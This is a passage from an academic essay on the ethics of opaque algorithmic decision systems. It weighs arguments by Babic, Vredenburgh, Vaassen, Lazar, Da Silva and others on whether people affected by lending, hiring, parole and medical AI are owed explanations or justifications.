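The comparison with translation also goes slightly too far. If the explanation is that the applicant's address raised her estimated risk, the bank can enter a different address and see whether the estimate falls. A reader who knows no German can't test a translation this way. The bank still wouldn't know everything the model relied on, but it could catch some false explanations.

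### Good reasons that the system never used

Babic and colleagues agree with Robbins about post hoc explanations, which two of them called "fool's gold" in an earlier article, *Algorithmic Explainability* (Babic and Cohen, 2023). One common method fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near a single case. The formula may fit Steve's refusal and be wrong about Stacey's, just as a straight line can touch a curve at only one point. But Babic and colleagues hold that people can still trust an opaque system with serious decisions, without an explanation, if it is reliable and justifiable.

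Two cases illustrate this view. The first is based on a neural network at Stanford that uses health records to predict whether a patient will die within three to twelve months. One of the main ethical questions is whether to tell the patient. Knowing how the network arrived at the prediction wouldn't make the news less disruptive to the rest of her life. The second is based on an algorithm for allocating donated organs. The question there is whether the right people get the organs, and only moral reasons can answer it. On this view, an explanation of how the system works is neither necessary nor sufficient for using it ethically in either case.

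The examples support the second half of that conclusion better than the first. A patient who hears that she will probably die within a year may well ask what the prediction is based on, because some causes are treatable. She could perhaps learn this from her physician rather than the network. But the physician would have to know that the network's prediction was based on the illness already diagnosed, and not on something the physician had missed.

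Babic and colleagues count a system as justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. Suppose an algorithm ranks 100 patients who need a kidney, placing 50 white patients, all in their fifties and in poor health, ahead of 50 Black patients, all in their twenties and in good health. Tom, who is Black, is 57th. People judging his place would compare his need, chance of surviving surgery and expected years of life gained with those of the other patients. They might also insist that race must not count, whatever the consequences. It is hard to see how anyone could defend the ranking, and none of this reasoning requires looking inside the algorithm.

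Babic and colleagues consider one possible defence, that the places came from a lottery, which some people would call fair whatever the result. They think a lottery would normally be a wrong way to allocate organs. This defence concerns how the ranking came about. A fair lottery would put all 50 white patients first about once in 10²⁹ draws, so nobody would believe the defence here. If the ranking were less extreme, people would need to know whether the hospital had really drawn lots. Babic and colleagues allow a justification to appeal to the process, the outcomes or both. A justification that appeals to the process still requires some knowledge of that process, though a hospital's records might supply it.

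Babic and colleagues describe their view as a way of doing what Robbins recommends, since it gives reasons for the decision without explaining how the decision-maker works. But they don't mention that they and Robbins disagree about which reasons matter. Robbins asks whether the motivating reasons, the considerations that actually produced a result, were good ones, while Babic and colleagues require only that good normative reasons exist.

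### The comparison with appeal courts

Babic and colleagues defend this position by comparing the reviewer of an algorithm with an appeal judge. In American federal courts, an appeal judge usually accepts the facts as the trial court found them and looks for legal errors. She reviews the quality of the reasons the trial judge gave, without investigating what really moved him. He may, for example, be a former prosecutor who is too favourable to the police without realising it. In the same way, people could review an algorithm's decision by asking whether good reasons support it, and ignore what produced it.

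In a footnote, they allow that it would matter if the trial judge had taken a bribe. This exception is more important than its place in a footnote suggests. A bribe matters because it shows that the reasons in the written opinion made no difference and the judge would have ruled for whoever paid. The same would be true of a lending model that refused people for their race. The bank might find respectable grounds for each refusal, but those grounds would not have affected who got a loan.

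A trial judge's reasons can also influence his ruling, because he may change his mind if he can't write a convincing opinion. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) describes giving reasons in law as part of deliberation as well as something courts publish afterwards. An opaque model has produced its output before anyone starts on the justification, so writing one can only affect what people do with the output. Babic and colleagues see some value in this. If treating the sickest patients first turned out to exclude one race, they say, having to justify the policy would give society a moment to "stop and think".

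By contrast, Deeks (2019) argues in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that judges should demand explanations of the machine learning results they encounter in their cases. Doing so would help determine what form explainable AI takes.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar objects to relying on justification alone. He separates three questions about power: what its holders decide, how they decide it, and whether they have the right to. Justifying a decision answers only the first. A wise and kind dictator might make excellent decisions, and people would still have good reason to overthrow him. The objection applies most clearly to governments and to companies that set rules for large parts of society. It is less clear that one bank among many governs its applicants. Lazar doesn't ask for a model's technical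 details, but he does want to know whether it relied on features that matter to the decision. A justification found afterwards can't show that.

### A second model that writes the argument

Some defenders of justifiability would let a machine supply the reasons. They imagine a two-part system called Justifiable AI. An opaque model recommends a decision, and a second model, trained on the relevant subject and on moral philosophy, writes an argument that the recommendation is correct. The argument doesn't have to describe how the first model reached its answer. A person reads the argument and decides whether to follow the recommendation.

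They add the second model because they think reliability, which satisfies London, is not enough to justify a decision to the people it affects. Suppose a psychiatrist is extremely good at predicting who will reoffend, and a parole board keeps a prisoner in jail on her advice. Her record is strong evidence that he is dangerous, but he and his family would still want to hear what makes him dangerous. If the board released him, the public might want to hear why he is no longer dangerous.

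The same philosophers argue that even an accurate explanation can mislead. In their example, Dave has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy could give him a few more years, but it would probably take away his appetite and cause mouth ulcers, and he sees little point in living if he can't enjoy the food he shares with his community. His physician, Susan, overlooks this and leans towards chemotherapy. The system recommends palliative care, partly because Dave's ethnic group correlates in its data with the factors that make palliative care right for him. If Susan learned only that the system had used his ethnicity, she might dismiss the recommendation as prejudiced, and Dave would get the wrong treatment. An argument from the second model would remind her how much food matters to him.

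This is a good example of a correct decision with a bad-looking motivating reason. But if Dave's records mention his background and nothing about meals, the second model's answer is also a guess based on his ethnicity. The argument's advantage is that Susan can check its claim about Dave by asking him.

Defenders of Justifiable AI argue that a system's reasons can matter even when another system is more reliable. Suppose system A is right 99 percent of the time, while system B is right 80 percent of the time but gives reasons. One might object that only reliability counts, so people should follow A when the two disagree. The defenders answer that it depends on B's reasons, which might show that this is one of the rare cases where A is wrong.

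That is possible, but the argument would have to be very good. Assume that there are only two possible answers and that the systems make their mistakes independently. They then disagree in two situations:

- A is right and B is wrong: 0.99 × 0.20 = 0.198
- A is wrong and B is right: 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008

Before anyone reads B's argument, the odds are about 25 to 1 in favour of A. Suppose that experts find B's arguments convincing 90 percent of the time when B is right and 30 percent when it is wrong. After a convincing argument, the chance that B is right is still only about 11 percent. An argument that merely sounds plausible could not overcome these odds, but one that points to a fact people can verify, for instance that the scan belongs to another patient, easily could.

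### Persuasive arguments for wrong decisions

The calculation depends on how often B produces a convincing argument for a wrong answer. If it can do this almost every time, its arguments are worthless as evidence and may do harm, because people will follow advice they would otherwise have questioned. This worry predates Justifiable AI. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) warn that someone could discourage people from contesting an unjustifiable decision by offering rational-looking grounds for it.

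One reply from defenders of Justifiable AI is that a sound argument justifies a decision even if people can't always tell sound arguments from unsound ones. This is true, but a hospital considering the system needs to know whether its staff can tell them apart. Another reply is that justifiability is meant to supplement reliability, not replace it. A more reliable first model makes fewer mistakes, so the second model has fewer wrong answers to defend. This reduces the number of misleading arguments but doesn't make the remaining ones easier to spot.

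Their third reply is that people are better at finding mistakes in other people's arguments than at constructing sound ones, which is why scientists have peer review. They also expect arguments for wrong answers to contain more invented facts and faulty steps, which an expert could notice. This is the most promising reply because it gives a reason to expect that reading the arguments will improve decisions. But it depends on the reader being an expert with time to check them. Susan may be such a reader, but a refused loan applicant usually isn't.

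In *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, Zhou and Joachims (2023) tested how easily a dishonest institution could defend its decisions. They used Florida records of people whom COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, had assessed before trial. Their own program searched 4,937 of the records for comparisons such as "people with this charge and this many earlier convictions reoffend less often than people who are arrested in general". Each comparison could use at most two facts, never race, sex or age, and had to pass a standard test of statistical significance. The program tried every combination and kept every comparison that passed, so some would pass by chance.

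Zhou and Joachims then used these comparisons to defend predictions about 1,235 other people. The predictions came from four sources: COMPAS, a racist system built to rank people by race, an imaginary system that always predicted reoffending correctly, and a random one. For 846 of these people, the program could defend either a high-risk or a low-risk prediction.

| Source of the predictions | Predictions with a supporting justification | Average share of people fitting a justification who got the matching prediction |
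| --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | 91% | 67% |
| Ranking by race | 88% | 61% |
| Perfect foresight | 92% | 66% |
| Random | 83% | 49% |

The middle column shows that someone who sees only her own case can learn almost nothing from a justification, since 88 percent of the racist system's predictions had one too. The last column shows what an auditor could find by comparing cases. If a justification was a good general reason for a prediction, most people who fitted it should have received that prediction. The racist system scored a little lower than COMPAS, but even perfect foresight scored only 66 percent, because such simple justifications have many exceptions. Zhou and Joachims found no natural cut-off between dishonest justifications and honest but simplified ones.

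Babic and colleagues could reply that these are not justifications in their sense. One favourable comparison is a reason for a prediction, but justifying a decision means weighing all the relevant reasons, and far fewer decisions could be justified that way. The reply is fair, although a letter refusing a loan is more likely to contain one favourable comparison than a full weighing of reasons. Babic and colleagues still think it is useful to demand justifications, while admitting that people can produce false ones, because a decision-maker who has to state a reason gives others something to challenge.

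This is more useful when the reason is specific. The defenders of Justifiable AI discuss a bank that refuses Sam, a Black applicant with a credit score of 680, because his score is below 720. The bank lends to similar white applicants with scores of 660 or above. Either limit would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so a loan officer who looks at one case at a time doesn't notice the unequal treatment. They propose auditing the justifications for consistency. This works well when the bank states a limit of 720, because a single loan to a comparable white applicant with a score of 690 contradicts it. If the bank had told Sam only that his credit score counted against him, the auditor would have found many exceptions and, like Zhou and Joachims, had no way to tell which were suspicious.

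### Who must give the reasons

Babic and colleagues write that "justifications are not automated". They doubt that a machine should decide which moral principles to apply, because no collection of facts settles that question. A program could learn what most people think is right, but most people can be wrong. American slavery would have been wrong however many people had supported it. On this view, people have to work out why a system's decisions are acceptable and answer for them, though not for every output. Nobody expects a justification for each trade an algorithm makes on the stock market, but a patient refused scarce treatment may have a right to one. For decisions in between, an institution could provide a justification when someone applies for it, much as courts hear appeals.

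In Justifiable AI, by contrast, the second model writes the moral argument as well as the factual one. Both proposals leave the final judgment to people, but they differ over who has to find the reasons, and this affects which mistakes each would catch. If people at the bank had to defend its lending as a whole, they would have to choose one credit score cutoff, and Sam could hold them to it. A model that writes a new argument for each applicant can use 720 for one and 660 for the next. The model would be more useful for Dave, because a hospital's general defence of its cancer policy wouldn't mention what he likes to eat, and the physician who should have thought of it had forgotten.

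## The view that affected people are owed an explanation

A bank might refuse a loan for good reasons that its staff could explain, yet tell the applicant nothing. If the refusal is correct, she has little to complain about on outcome-based grounds. Several philosophers think she still has a complaint because of how the bank treated her.

Kate Vredenburgh's main real-life example in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) comes from the schools of Washington, D.C. In 2009, when only 8 percent of the city's eighth graders were at grade level in maths, the city introduced IMPACT, a model that scored teachers to help it decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher whose colleagues the city had dismissed, asked how it could justify a measure it was "unable to provide an explanation" for.

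Vredenburgh compares such cases to that of Josef K. in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whom officials arrest and eventually execute without telling him the charge. Because K. doesn't know the rules or the charge, he can't follow the rules to avoid punishment or defend himself against the accusation. She says he lacks *informed self-advocacy*, which consists of three abilities. *Representation* is the ability to tell decision-makers about one's interests and values, for example while they are making the rules. *Agency* is the ability to plan one's actions to meet the rules. *Accountability* is the ability to get mistakes and unfairness corrected afterwards.

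A loan applicant exercises representation if she tells the bank that its cut-off excludes people with irregular incomes. She exercises agency if she pays off a debt before applying, and accountability if she shows that the bank has confused her with someone else. These abilities support one another. For example, few people would spend three years paying off debts if a clerical error they couldn't correct might undo the work.

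### Institutions that people cannot avoid

Vredenburgh argues that informed self-advocacy matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't avoid. In a hierarchy, some people can give others orders and decide who gets what, so they can abuse their position. The people in charge may also not know how a rule affects those below them, who may not know what the rule is. But hierarchies are useful, and protecting everyone against all of them would be too burdensome. She therefore asks for protection only where an institution unavoidably coerces or manipulates people, or distributes goods they can't reasonably do without.

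A state that punishes people clearly qualifies. A bank is a harder case, because a refused applicant can try another bank. Vredenburgh thinks that credit matters more in a society where poorer people need it to get an education, and that any one bank's criteria matter less if banks use different scoring models. But if the company that supplied the loan model also sold it to other banks, the applicant may get the same answer from them.

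*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) gives two reasons to doubt that the bank can defend its methods by saying she agreed to them when she applied. She can't give informed consent to a process she knows almost nothing about, and her consent isn't voluntary if she can't reasonably be expected to do without the loan. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, reject the idea that consent is a one-time transaction. They base a right to explanation on trust between a business and the people whose data it uses.

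### From an interest to a right

Not every interest gives someone a right. Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating rights as limits on what decision-makers may do at their own discretion. Such a limit has to meet three conditions:

1. It protects an interest that is weighty, widespread and under threat.
2. It is necessary, meaning that it protects the interest better than the alternatives would.
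3. Its cost is tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject it.

The second condition raises the question of why evidence of wrongdoing wouldn't be enough. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for and got none of them. Every employer had used a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder. Although nobody had explained the rejections, the test result gave his father, a retired lawyer, enough to file a discrimination complaint with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

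Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score probably won't know that the employer was using the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that credit scores are doubtful evidence of it. To contest the decision, she needs to know why the employer thought the score was relevant.

This shows that a bare fact can be useless without the reason behind it, but not that the applicant must do the checking herself. A regulator who knew what credit scores can predict could protect her without teaching her about them. Vredenburgh goes part of the way towards this by proposing that people get free experts and advocates, much like the caseworkers who help people claim welfare benefits. An expert who sees many cases can also notice patterns that no single applicant could. But no regulator can plan an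 applicant's finances for her. The argument from necessity is therefore stronger for agency than for accountability. (Philosophers also disagree about whether institutions could give useful explanations at a tolerable cost.)

### Rules and causes

Vredenburgh asks for two kinds of explanation. One states the relevant rule and the main normative reasons for it, which people need for representation and accountability. The other helps people plan by describing what generally causes the results that the rule rewards. Neither describes each step of a model's calculation, and they usually don't give the motivating reasons behind a particular decision.

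The bank might tell the loan applicant that it refuses people with an estimated default risk above 20 percent because it would lose money on them. It might add that people with large debts default more often because one bad month leaves them unable to pay, so paying off debts lowers the risk. This second statement is about borrowers in general and doesn't tell the applicant what made the model estimate her risk at 30 percent. Vredenburgh sees an advantage in this, because people who know the real causes of default have a reason to become safer borrowers, while people who know only the model's indicators have a reason to manipulate those indicators.

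But suppose that the applicant pays off her debts and becomes a safer borrower, while the model keeps her estimate at 28 percent because the estimate depends mostly on her postcode. What the bank told her about default was true, but it didn't help her. Vredenburgh partly anticipates this problem, noting that a scoring system may favour one way of becoming creditworthy over another, so people need the rules as well as the causes. The relevant rule then has to include, in outline, how the model gets from an application to an estimate, as well as the 20 percent cut-off.

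Vredenburgh calls this outline *functional transparency*, a term she takes from the philosopher Kathleen Creel. If the model is too complex to outline directly, developers can build a simpler model with explicit rules and check that the two agree on new applications. The right to an explanation therefore requires some knowledge of how the model works, but far less than a full account.

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to find people who had claimed too much in benefits, shows why it is important to know the rules. It averaged each person's yearly income over the year's fortnights. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months of seasonal work and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including those in which she rightly claimed benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could challenge their debt notices without knowing how the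 system had handled their own cases. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) similarly argues for disclosing the procedures and indicators behind automated decisions, so that people can challenge mistaken ones.

Robodebt is a good argument against secrecy. It is less relevant to complexity, because the method was a simple division that anyone could follow once they knew about it. With a neural network, someone can know the rule without knowing how the network works.

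Vredenburgh would allow some complex models, since accurate ones can help distribute benefits and burdens fairly. She would ban an opaque procedure that distributes harms or entitlements if the stakes are high and people have no opportunity to learn how to meet its rules. She discusses credit as an entitlement, so the loan model could fall under this ban. For other benefits, such as jobs, she allows more abstract explanations, as long as all candidates are equally able to use them.

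If the opaque model makes fewer errors, that only partly weakens her argument. Fewer people would need to correct a mistake, but applicants would still want to plan and to have their interests considered when the bank makes its rules. Under the condition on cost, a large gain in accuracy could still count against the right to an explanation, because someone who got a loan only thanks to the better model might reasonably object to losing it.

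### Planning around a system that makes few mistakes

In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) separates the interest in planning from worries about errors. He imagines that a government fills all its jobs using GOV-1, a program that reads a questionnaire from each applicant. No person or other program would choose better candidates. GOV-1 is also fair, the public trusts it, the government takes responsibility for its mistakes, and anyone it rejects can ask for an assessment that doesn't use AI. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers.

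A student who wants a government job then can't tell whether to aim for high grades or a place on an international exchange. She may give up her role in the student union for an extra maths course when the union would have helped her more. She also can't weigh the job against other things she wants, such as a family or time for friends, because she doesn't know what getting it would take. Vaassen concludes that opacity undermines her autonomy, her ability to shape her life according to her own goals. It also makes her less responsible for failing to get the job.

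According to Vaassen, a system is opaque to someone to the extent that she can't grasp the causal explanations of its results. He counts one thing as a cause of another if changing the first, with the other causes held fixed, changes the second or its probability. By this definition, a bank could make its loan model more transparent by running thousands of altered applications through it and publishing the changes that usually lower its estimate, even if nobody could follow its calculations.

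The autonomy argument thus supports knowledge of the rules, meaning dependable patterns that link inputs to outputs. A pattern that holds only for a few unusual applicants wouldn't help most people. Vaassen adds that one suggestion won't suit everyone, since some people can find a better-paid job more easily than they can move house. The refused applicant should therefore hear of several ways to lower her estimate. If the estimate depends mainly on something she can't change, such as the length of her credit history, the explanation gives her less control, but she at least learns to stop spending money on applications.

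This argument holds even if the opaque system makes fewer errors, because Vaassen's example assumes that it does. But Vaassen values transparency as a means to autonomy and accepts that other goods can outweigh it, so the argument doesn't show that the government should stop using GOV-1. If people learned that GOV-1 rewards membership of a debate club, for example, students might join only to get the job, and membership would become a worse sign of ability. If it favoured graduates of expensive private universities, publishing this might mainly help the rich.

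The comparison becomes difficult when the readable model is less accurate. Suppose the opaque loan model wrongly refuses 30 of every 1,000 creditworthy applicants and a readable one wrongly refuses 50. The readable model helps all 1,000 to plan, but it wrongly refuses 20 more of them. Vaassen's argument gives the bank a reason to count the benefit to the 1,000, but doesn't establish how much that benefit is worth. The bank may also be able to avoid the extra refusals by finding the useful patterns without replacing the opaque model.

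### Whether the bank has considered the applicant

An applicant might also object to how the decision was made, which happens before anyone owes her an explanation. If a loan officer refuses her a loan after reading only half of her file, the refusal may be correct, but he never properly considered her case, and telling her so afterwards would not put this right.

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, base their case against some opaque systems on *duties of consideration*, which decision-makers owe to the people they judge. Some of these duties are epistemic and concern the accuracy of the decision-maker's beliefs, evidence the decision-maker ignores, and evidence it would be immoral to use. Others are practical and concern, among other things, the rules for turning evidence into a decision. Grant and colleagues hold that using an automated system for loans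 or parole sometimes violates these duties, and that this is a weighty reason against using opaque systems, though they don't treat it as a ban.

The duties call for different kinds of knowledge. Trials can show how accurate the loan model is, and a list of its inputs shows some of the evidence it ignores. It is harder to find out whether it uses immoral evidence, such as facts that stand in for race.

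The officer also needs some idea of what produced the estimate to give new evidence its proper weight. Suppose the applicant brings a letter in which her employer promises her a permanent contract, and the model has no input for this. The letter should lower the 30 percent estimate a lot if the estimate already reflects her insecure work, through her frequent changes of employer, but much less if it came from missed payments. This duty therefore supports knowledge of the model's motivating reasons.

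A more accurate model makes the duty of accuracy easier to meet, but it can bring that duty into conflict with the duty not to ignore evidence. Officers who read applicants' letters might let a well-written one sway them and predict less accurately than the model alone. A defender of tested results would ask why an applicant should want attention that makes mistakes about her more likely. The applicant could answer that a parole board, too, should hear a prisoner before keeping him in prison, even if hearing him rarely improves its predictions. That argument seems stronger when the decision is about prison than when it is about a small loan.

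Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, argue that the failure lies with the loan officer. They hold that moral duties are reciprocal, so a business owner who demands that the bank judge her application on its merits must accept that the officer could demand the same if they changed places. Both must be able to give and share reasons. An officer who approves an opaque recommendation can say only that the AI made the recommendation, so the officer acts as the AI's instrument. An explanation of what drove the recommendation would let the officer judge those reasons and either adopt them as her own or reject them.

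However, if the officer knows that the model has predicted default better than she does, that record is another possible reason for her to refuse the applicant. A doctor who relies on a laboratory's blood test without knowing the chemistry isn't the laboratory's instrument. Brand and Nannini's argument applies most clearly to an officer who knows neither the reasons for the score nor the model's record. If she knows the record, the remaining complaint is that she would have the same reason to refuse everyone the model scores badly.

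### Power that people can check

Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* starts from the power that such systems give the people who control them. The company that makes COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending, can influence bail decisions in many American jurisdictions at once by telling its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Previously, nobody could do that without going through legislatures or courts.

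In Lazar's terms, people exercise power *legitimately* if they keep to the proper limits and procedures, and with *authority* if they have the right to exercise it. His central claim is that both depend on publicity, meaning that the people who authorise a power must be able to find out whether its holders meet both conditions. On this view, the fact that nobody can check a power is itself a defect in it, which gives a political version of the evidential claim a moral role.

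In one of Lazar's examples, a town uses a computer to choose 1,000 litter constables at random. The system notifies them secretly and keeps no record. The next day, a stranger orders you to pick up some litter. She may be a constable, but neither you nor anyone nearby can tell. Lazar thinks the town has therefore failed to give the constables any authority.

The example makes a good case for publicity, but people only need to check whom the town appointed. A public list of names would let them do that, even if nobody understood the software that drew them. Much of what Lazar wants explained is similar. He asks what rules a system applies, what data it uses as evidence, who made the important choices, and who authorised them. He also asks whether changing only a person's race would change the result, and whether a trivial change in the data would reverse it. People could find out a good deal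 about both by testing the system from outside. Knowing how the system works matters more directly for his request that, where possible, developers be able to identify how much each feature contributed to the result.

Lazar says that decision-makers owe explanations primarily to the political community, and only partly to the person they judge. The explanations should let a reasonably competent citizen tell that the system is legitimate. They can concern the system as a whole, and decision-makers need only be able to provide them on request. When openness would defeat the purpose, as with military secrets, decision-makers can give the explanations to the public's representatives.

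If secrecy were justified, a bank could meet Lazar's requirement by explaining its model to a parliamentary committee behind closed doors, even if an applicant it had refused learned nothing. Vredenburgh's right to an explanation would protect that applicant. But Lazar's argument, unlike Vredenburgh's, covers people who never apply for a loan but have an interest in how their country's banks use their power.

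Lazar's view may entitle the applicant to even less, because he distinguishes three relations between the public and those who hold power over it. Governments act in the public's name. Some companies act on its behalf, as online platforms do when they enforce copyright law. Ordinary companies act only by its leave, so they must be able to show that they have permission, but the standards of procedural legitimacy may not apply to them. A bank that lends its own money seems to belong in this last group, though it would owe the public much more if it ran a government loan scheme for students.

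Lazar's argument largely holds even if the opaque system makes fewer errors, since he doesn't think competence gives anyone the right to rule. He compares a community that relies on systems nobody understands with a person who follows horoscopes and happens to do well. He thinks this person controls her life less than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. The horoscope is a poor comparison for a well-tested system, because it is right only by luck. But Lazar can still say that test results don't reveal the value judgments engineers made on the public's behalf.

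Lazar also replies directly to London. He argues that people accept unexplained treatments because researchers can test them in trials, and because patients have good reason to trust doctors who share their goals. These conditions often fail elsewhere, as in lending. But Lazar's version of the moral claim has exceptions, because he allows an extremely valuable goal to override the demand for legitimacy.

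### Review in place of explanation

In *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Da Silva accepts that powerful institutions must justify themselves but denies that this requires explainable systems. The argument concerns *public reason*, the idea developed by John Rawls that political decisions need reasons acceptable to citizens with different views of life. Jocelyn Maclure had used this idea to argue that organisations should have a legal duty to be able to explain any algorithmic decision that affects people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. Maclure admitted that human thinking is opaque too, but pointed out that courts and review bodies make people give public reasons for their decisions.

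Da Silva replies that medicine already has institutions that can do this for opaque AI. Ethics boards oversee many of the trials. Regulators review medical devices for safety and efficacy before anyone can sell them. Public health systems may then assess quality and cost, and professional guidelines and liability law restrict how doctors use the devices. Each stage can supply reasons for or against using a tool, and none requires an explanation of how the tool works internally. Where the reviews are too lax, Da Silva would make them stricter, for instance with higher standards of evidence and regular outside audits.

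Maclure therefore faces a dilemma. If public reason requires an account of how a tool reaches its outputs, it would exclude beneficial tools for the sake of explanations that may be inaccurate or misleading. If it requires only good reasons for allowing the tool, London and other defenders of opaque systems can accept it, since they are trying to give such reasons.

Da Silva extends the argument to rationing, where a government decides who gets scarce treatment. A widely used standard, from Norman Daniels and James Sabin, requires that:

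- the decisions and the reasons for them are public;
- the reasons are relevant ones that the people concerned could be expected to accept;
- people can seek review and appeal;
- regulation guarantees all of this.

Da Silva thinks an opaque system can meet the standard. He imagines a tool that keeps outperforming doctors on varied groups of patients, even though a post hoc method produces a strange explanation of its recommendations. Da Silva thinks regulators should investigate the oddity but leave the tool in use. The example supports a need to know how well the tool performs and why it is permitted. Explanations may help with an audit, but a tool that passes other demanding audits doesn't have to be explainable.

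Da Silva's argument is persuasive for diagnosis, but it is explicitly about medicine and defends at least the lower-risk tools, so it doesn't settle the loan case. People prepare to qualify for loans and jobs in a way that patients don't prepare for a correct diagnosis, and no review of safety and efficacy gives them the information they need to do so. Da Silva could therefore be right about medical tools without refuting Vredenburgh's and Vaassen's arguments about planning.

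Defenders of explanation can also argue from the requirement that people be able to appeal. Suppose a regulator tested the loan model thoroughly and found that it wrongly refuses 3 percent of creditworthy applicants. The refused woman believes she is one of them. The test can't show whether she is, because it measured the model's performance across many people. She can correct errors in her data, but if the data are right, she has to argue that the model's assessment of her is wrong without knowing which factors counted against her.

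The bank could offer her a second assessment without AI, as the government does in Vaassen's example. If a loan officer then puts her risk at 12 percent, the bank has to choose between that figure and the model's 30 percent. An appeal can't change the decision if the bank always follows the model, but always following the officer gives up the model's greater accuracy whenever someone appeals. The bank can't tell from its records which of them to trust, because it seldom lends to people the model rejects. To find out, it could lend to some of these people for a few years, at its own risk.

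An explanation could help her sooner. If it showed that the estimate came mostly from her frequent changes of address, and the officer knew she had moved because she was in the army, he would have a specific reason to think the model was wrong about her. He would only need to know which consideration mattered most and be able to trust that it really did. Da Silva could accept such an explanation as part of an appeal and still deny that every opaque system needs an explanation.

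## What comparisons with bridges, bread and medicines show

Da Silva would let regulators vouch for opaque medical tools, as they already do for other things people use without understanding them. People drive over bridges without knowing how the steel carries the load, eat bread without knowing what yeast does, and take paracetamol although nobody fully knows how it works. Defenders of opaque AI see no reason to treat a neural network differently. *Lost in digitalization*, an article about the individual patient in digital medicine, calls the medical version the "proof is in the pudding" argument.

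The argument is that people can judge whether it is right to use bridges, bread and medicines without knowing how they work, and that AI is like them in the ways that matter. The first premise is obviously true, and it refutes the view that using something unexplained is always wrong. The second is much less certain, because something makes up for people's ignorance about bridges and medicines, and the comparison holds only if an AI system has something similar.

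### Who understands the bridge

London uses structural engineering as the model of expertise whose practitioners can explain their methods. An engineer planning a bridge knows which features of the site and materials matter, what stresses the traffic will cause and how much each design can tolerate. She can quantify these for a particular river and simulate how the structure will behave, within a known margin of error. She can also tell the town council why a pillar has to stand where it does, and that they are free to choose the shape of the railings. London traces this ideal to Aristotle's *techne*, a practical skill whose possessor knows why her methods work. Aristotle contrasted it with mere experience, as when someone knows that chicken is healthy but not that it is healthy because it is lean.

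The driver can safely do without this knowledge because the engineer has used it to work out the bridge's weight limit. If she drives a heavy lorry, she needs to know that limit, which is on a sign. Bridges therefore show that the public can do without an explanation when experts have one. The refused loan applicant, like the driver, has no explanation, but no expert has one either, because even the model's developers can't follow how it reached 30 percent.

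People who use the analogy often overlook the difference between things their users don't understand and things nobody understands. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* lists paracetamol, laboratory tests and MRI scanners together as things clinicians use without fully understanding them. A doctor may not know how a scanner turns magnetic signals into an image, but physicists do. Of the three, only paracetamol is a precedent for a model that nobody understands. In *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) add that even the users of complex machines need some knowledge of them. Only specialists may operate radiography machines, because the operator has to guard against the ways the machines can fail.

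Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, uses the comparison with engineering to argue against opaque AI. He holds that engineers have always had a theory that predicts what their device will do with any given input. On his view, they test mainly to confirm the theory, which then covers the cases nobody tested. He imagines a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. Even after passing 120 tests, it could get the next pair of numbers wrong, whereas people can trust an ordinary calculator's next answer because they know the procedure it follows. Worden thinks a neural network is like the table, since the only theory of it would be a list of billions of connection weights, and the only way to get a prediction from the list is to run the network.

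Passing a test can show more than Worden allows when he says that a network that passes a test has passed that test and nothing more. If the tester picks her 120 pairs at random, a table that gives wrong answers for 5 percent of all pairs will pass every test only about once in 470 attempts (0.95¹²⁰ ≈ 0.002). If the table passes, she can be fairly confident that its error rate is below 5 percent. But she can't say which answers are wrong, or how the table does on kinds of numbers she didn't sample. Random tests support claims about the average over similar cases, while a good theory supports claims about each one. An average is more useful to a bank that makes thousands of loans than to an engineer who is building one bridge.

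His history is also doubtful. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for about a century before Sadi Carnot laid the foundations of thermodynamics in 1824, so their builders relied on partial theories and a lot of experience. A simple theory can also describe a system with many parts. Nobody can track every molecule of steam in a boiler, but we can predict from the pressure when the boiler is in danger of bursting. Worden says that no such theory of a large neural network is possible, but the number of weights doesn't prove this.

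### Medicines that nobody could explain

Medicines are a better precedent, because even the experts didn't know how some of them worked. London's examples are aspirin, which physicians prescribed for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and lithium, which has steadied patients' moods for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. *Data over dialogue* (2025) lists other examples from the debate, including penicillin and the antidepressants known as SSRIs. According to the eCFR, the online edition of the US federal regulations, if nobody knows how an older prescription drug works, its labelling must say so, but the manufacturer may still sell it.

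London also thinks that explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer with radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing as much tissue as possible made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another case, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. They stopped the trial early because these people had higher rates of cancer and death than the control group. Both cases show that a plausible explanation is not enough to justify a treatment.

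Cinà and colleagues call the comparison with medicines misguided. They argue that doctors' tolerance of unknown mechanisms is not an ideal to copy, and that researchers should keep trying to find out why treatments work. London could agree, since doctors were right to use aspirin while that research went on. They also object, more practically, that most drugs fail in trials, so starting many trials of tools that nobody understands would be unwise. They say developers already discard most models before testing because explanation methods show them to be clinically implausible.

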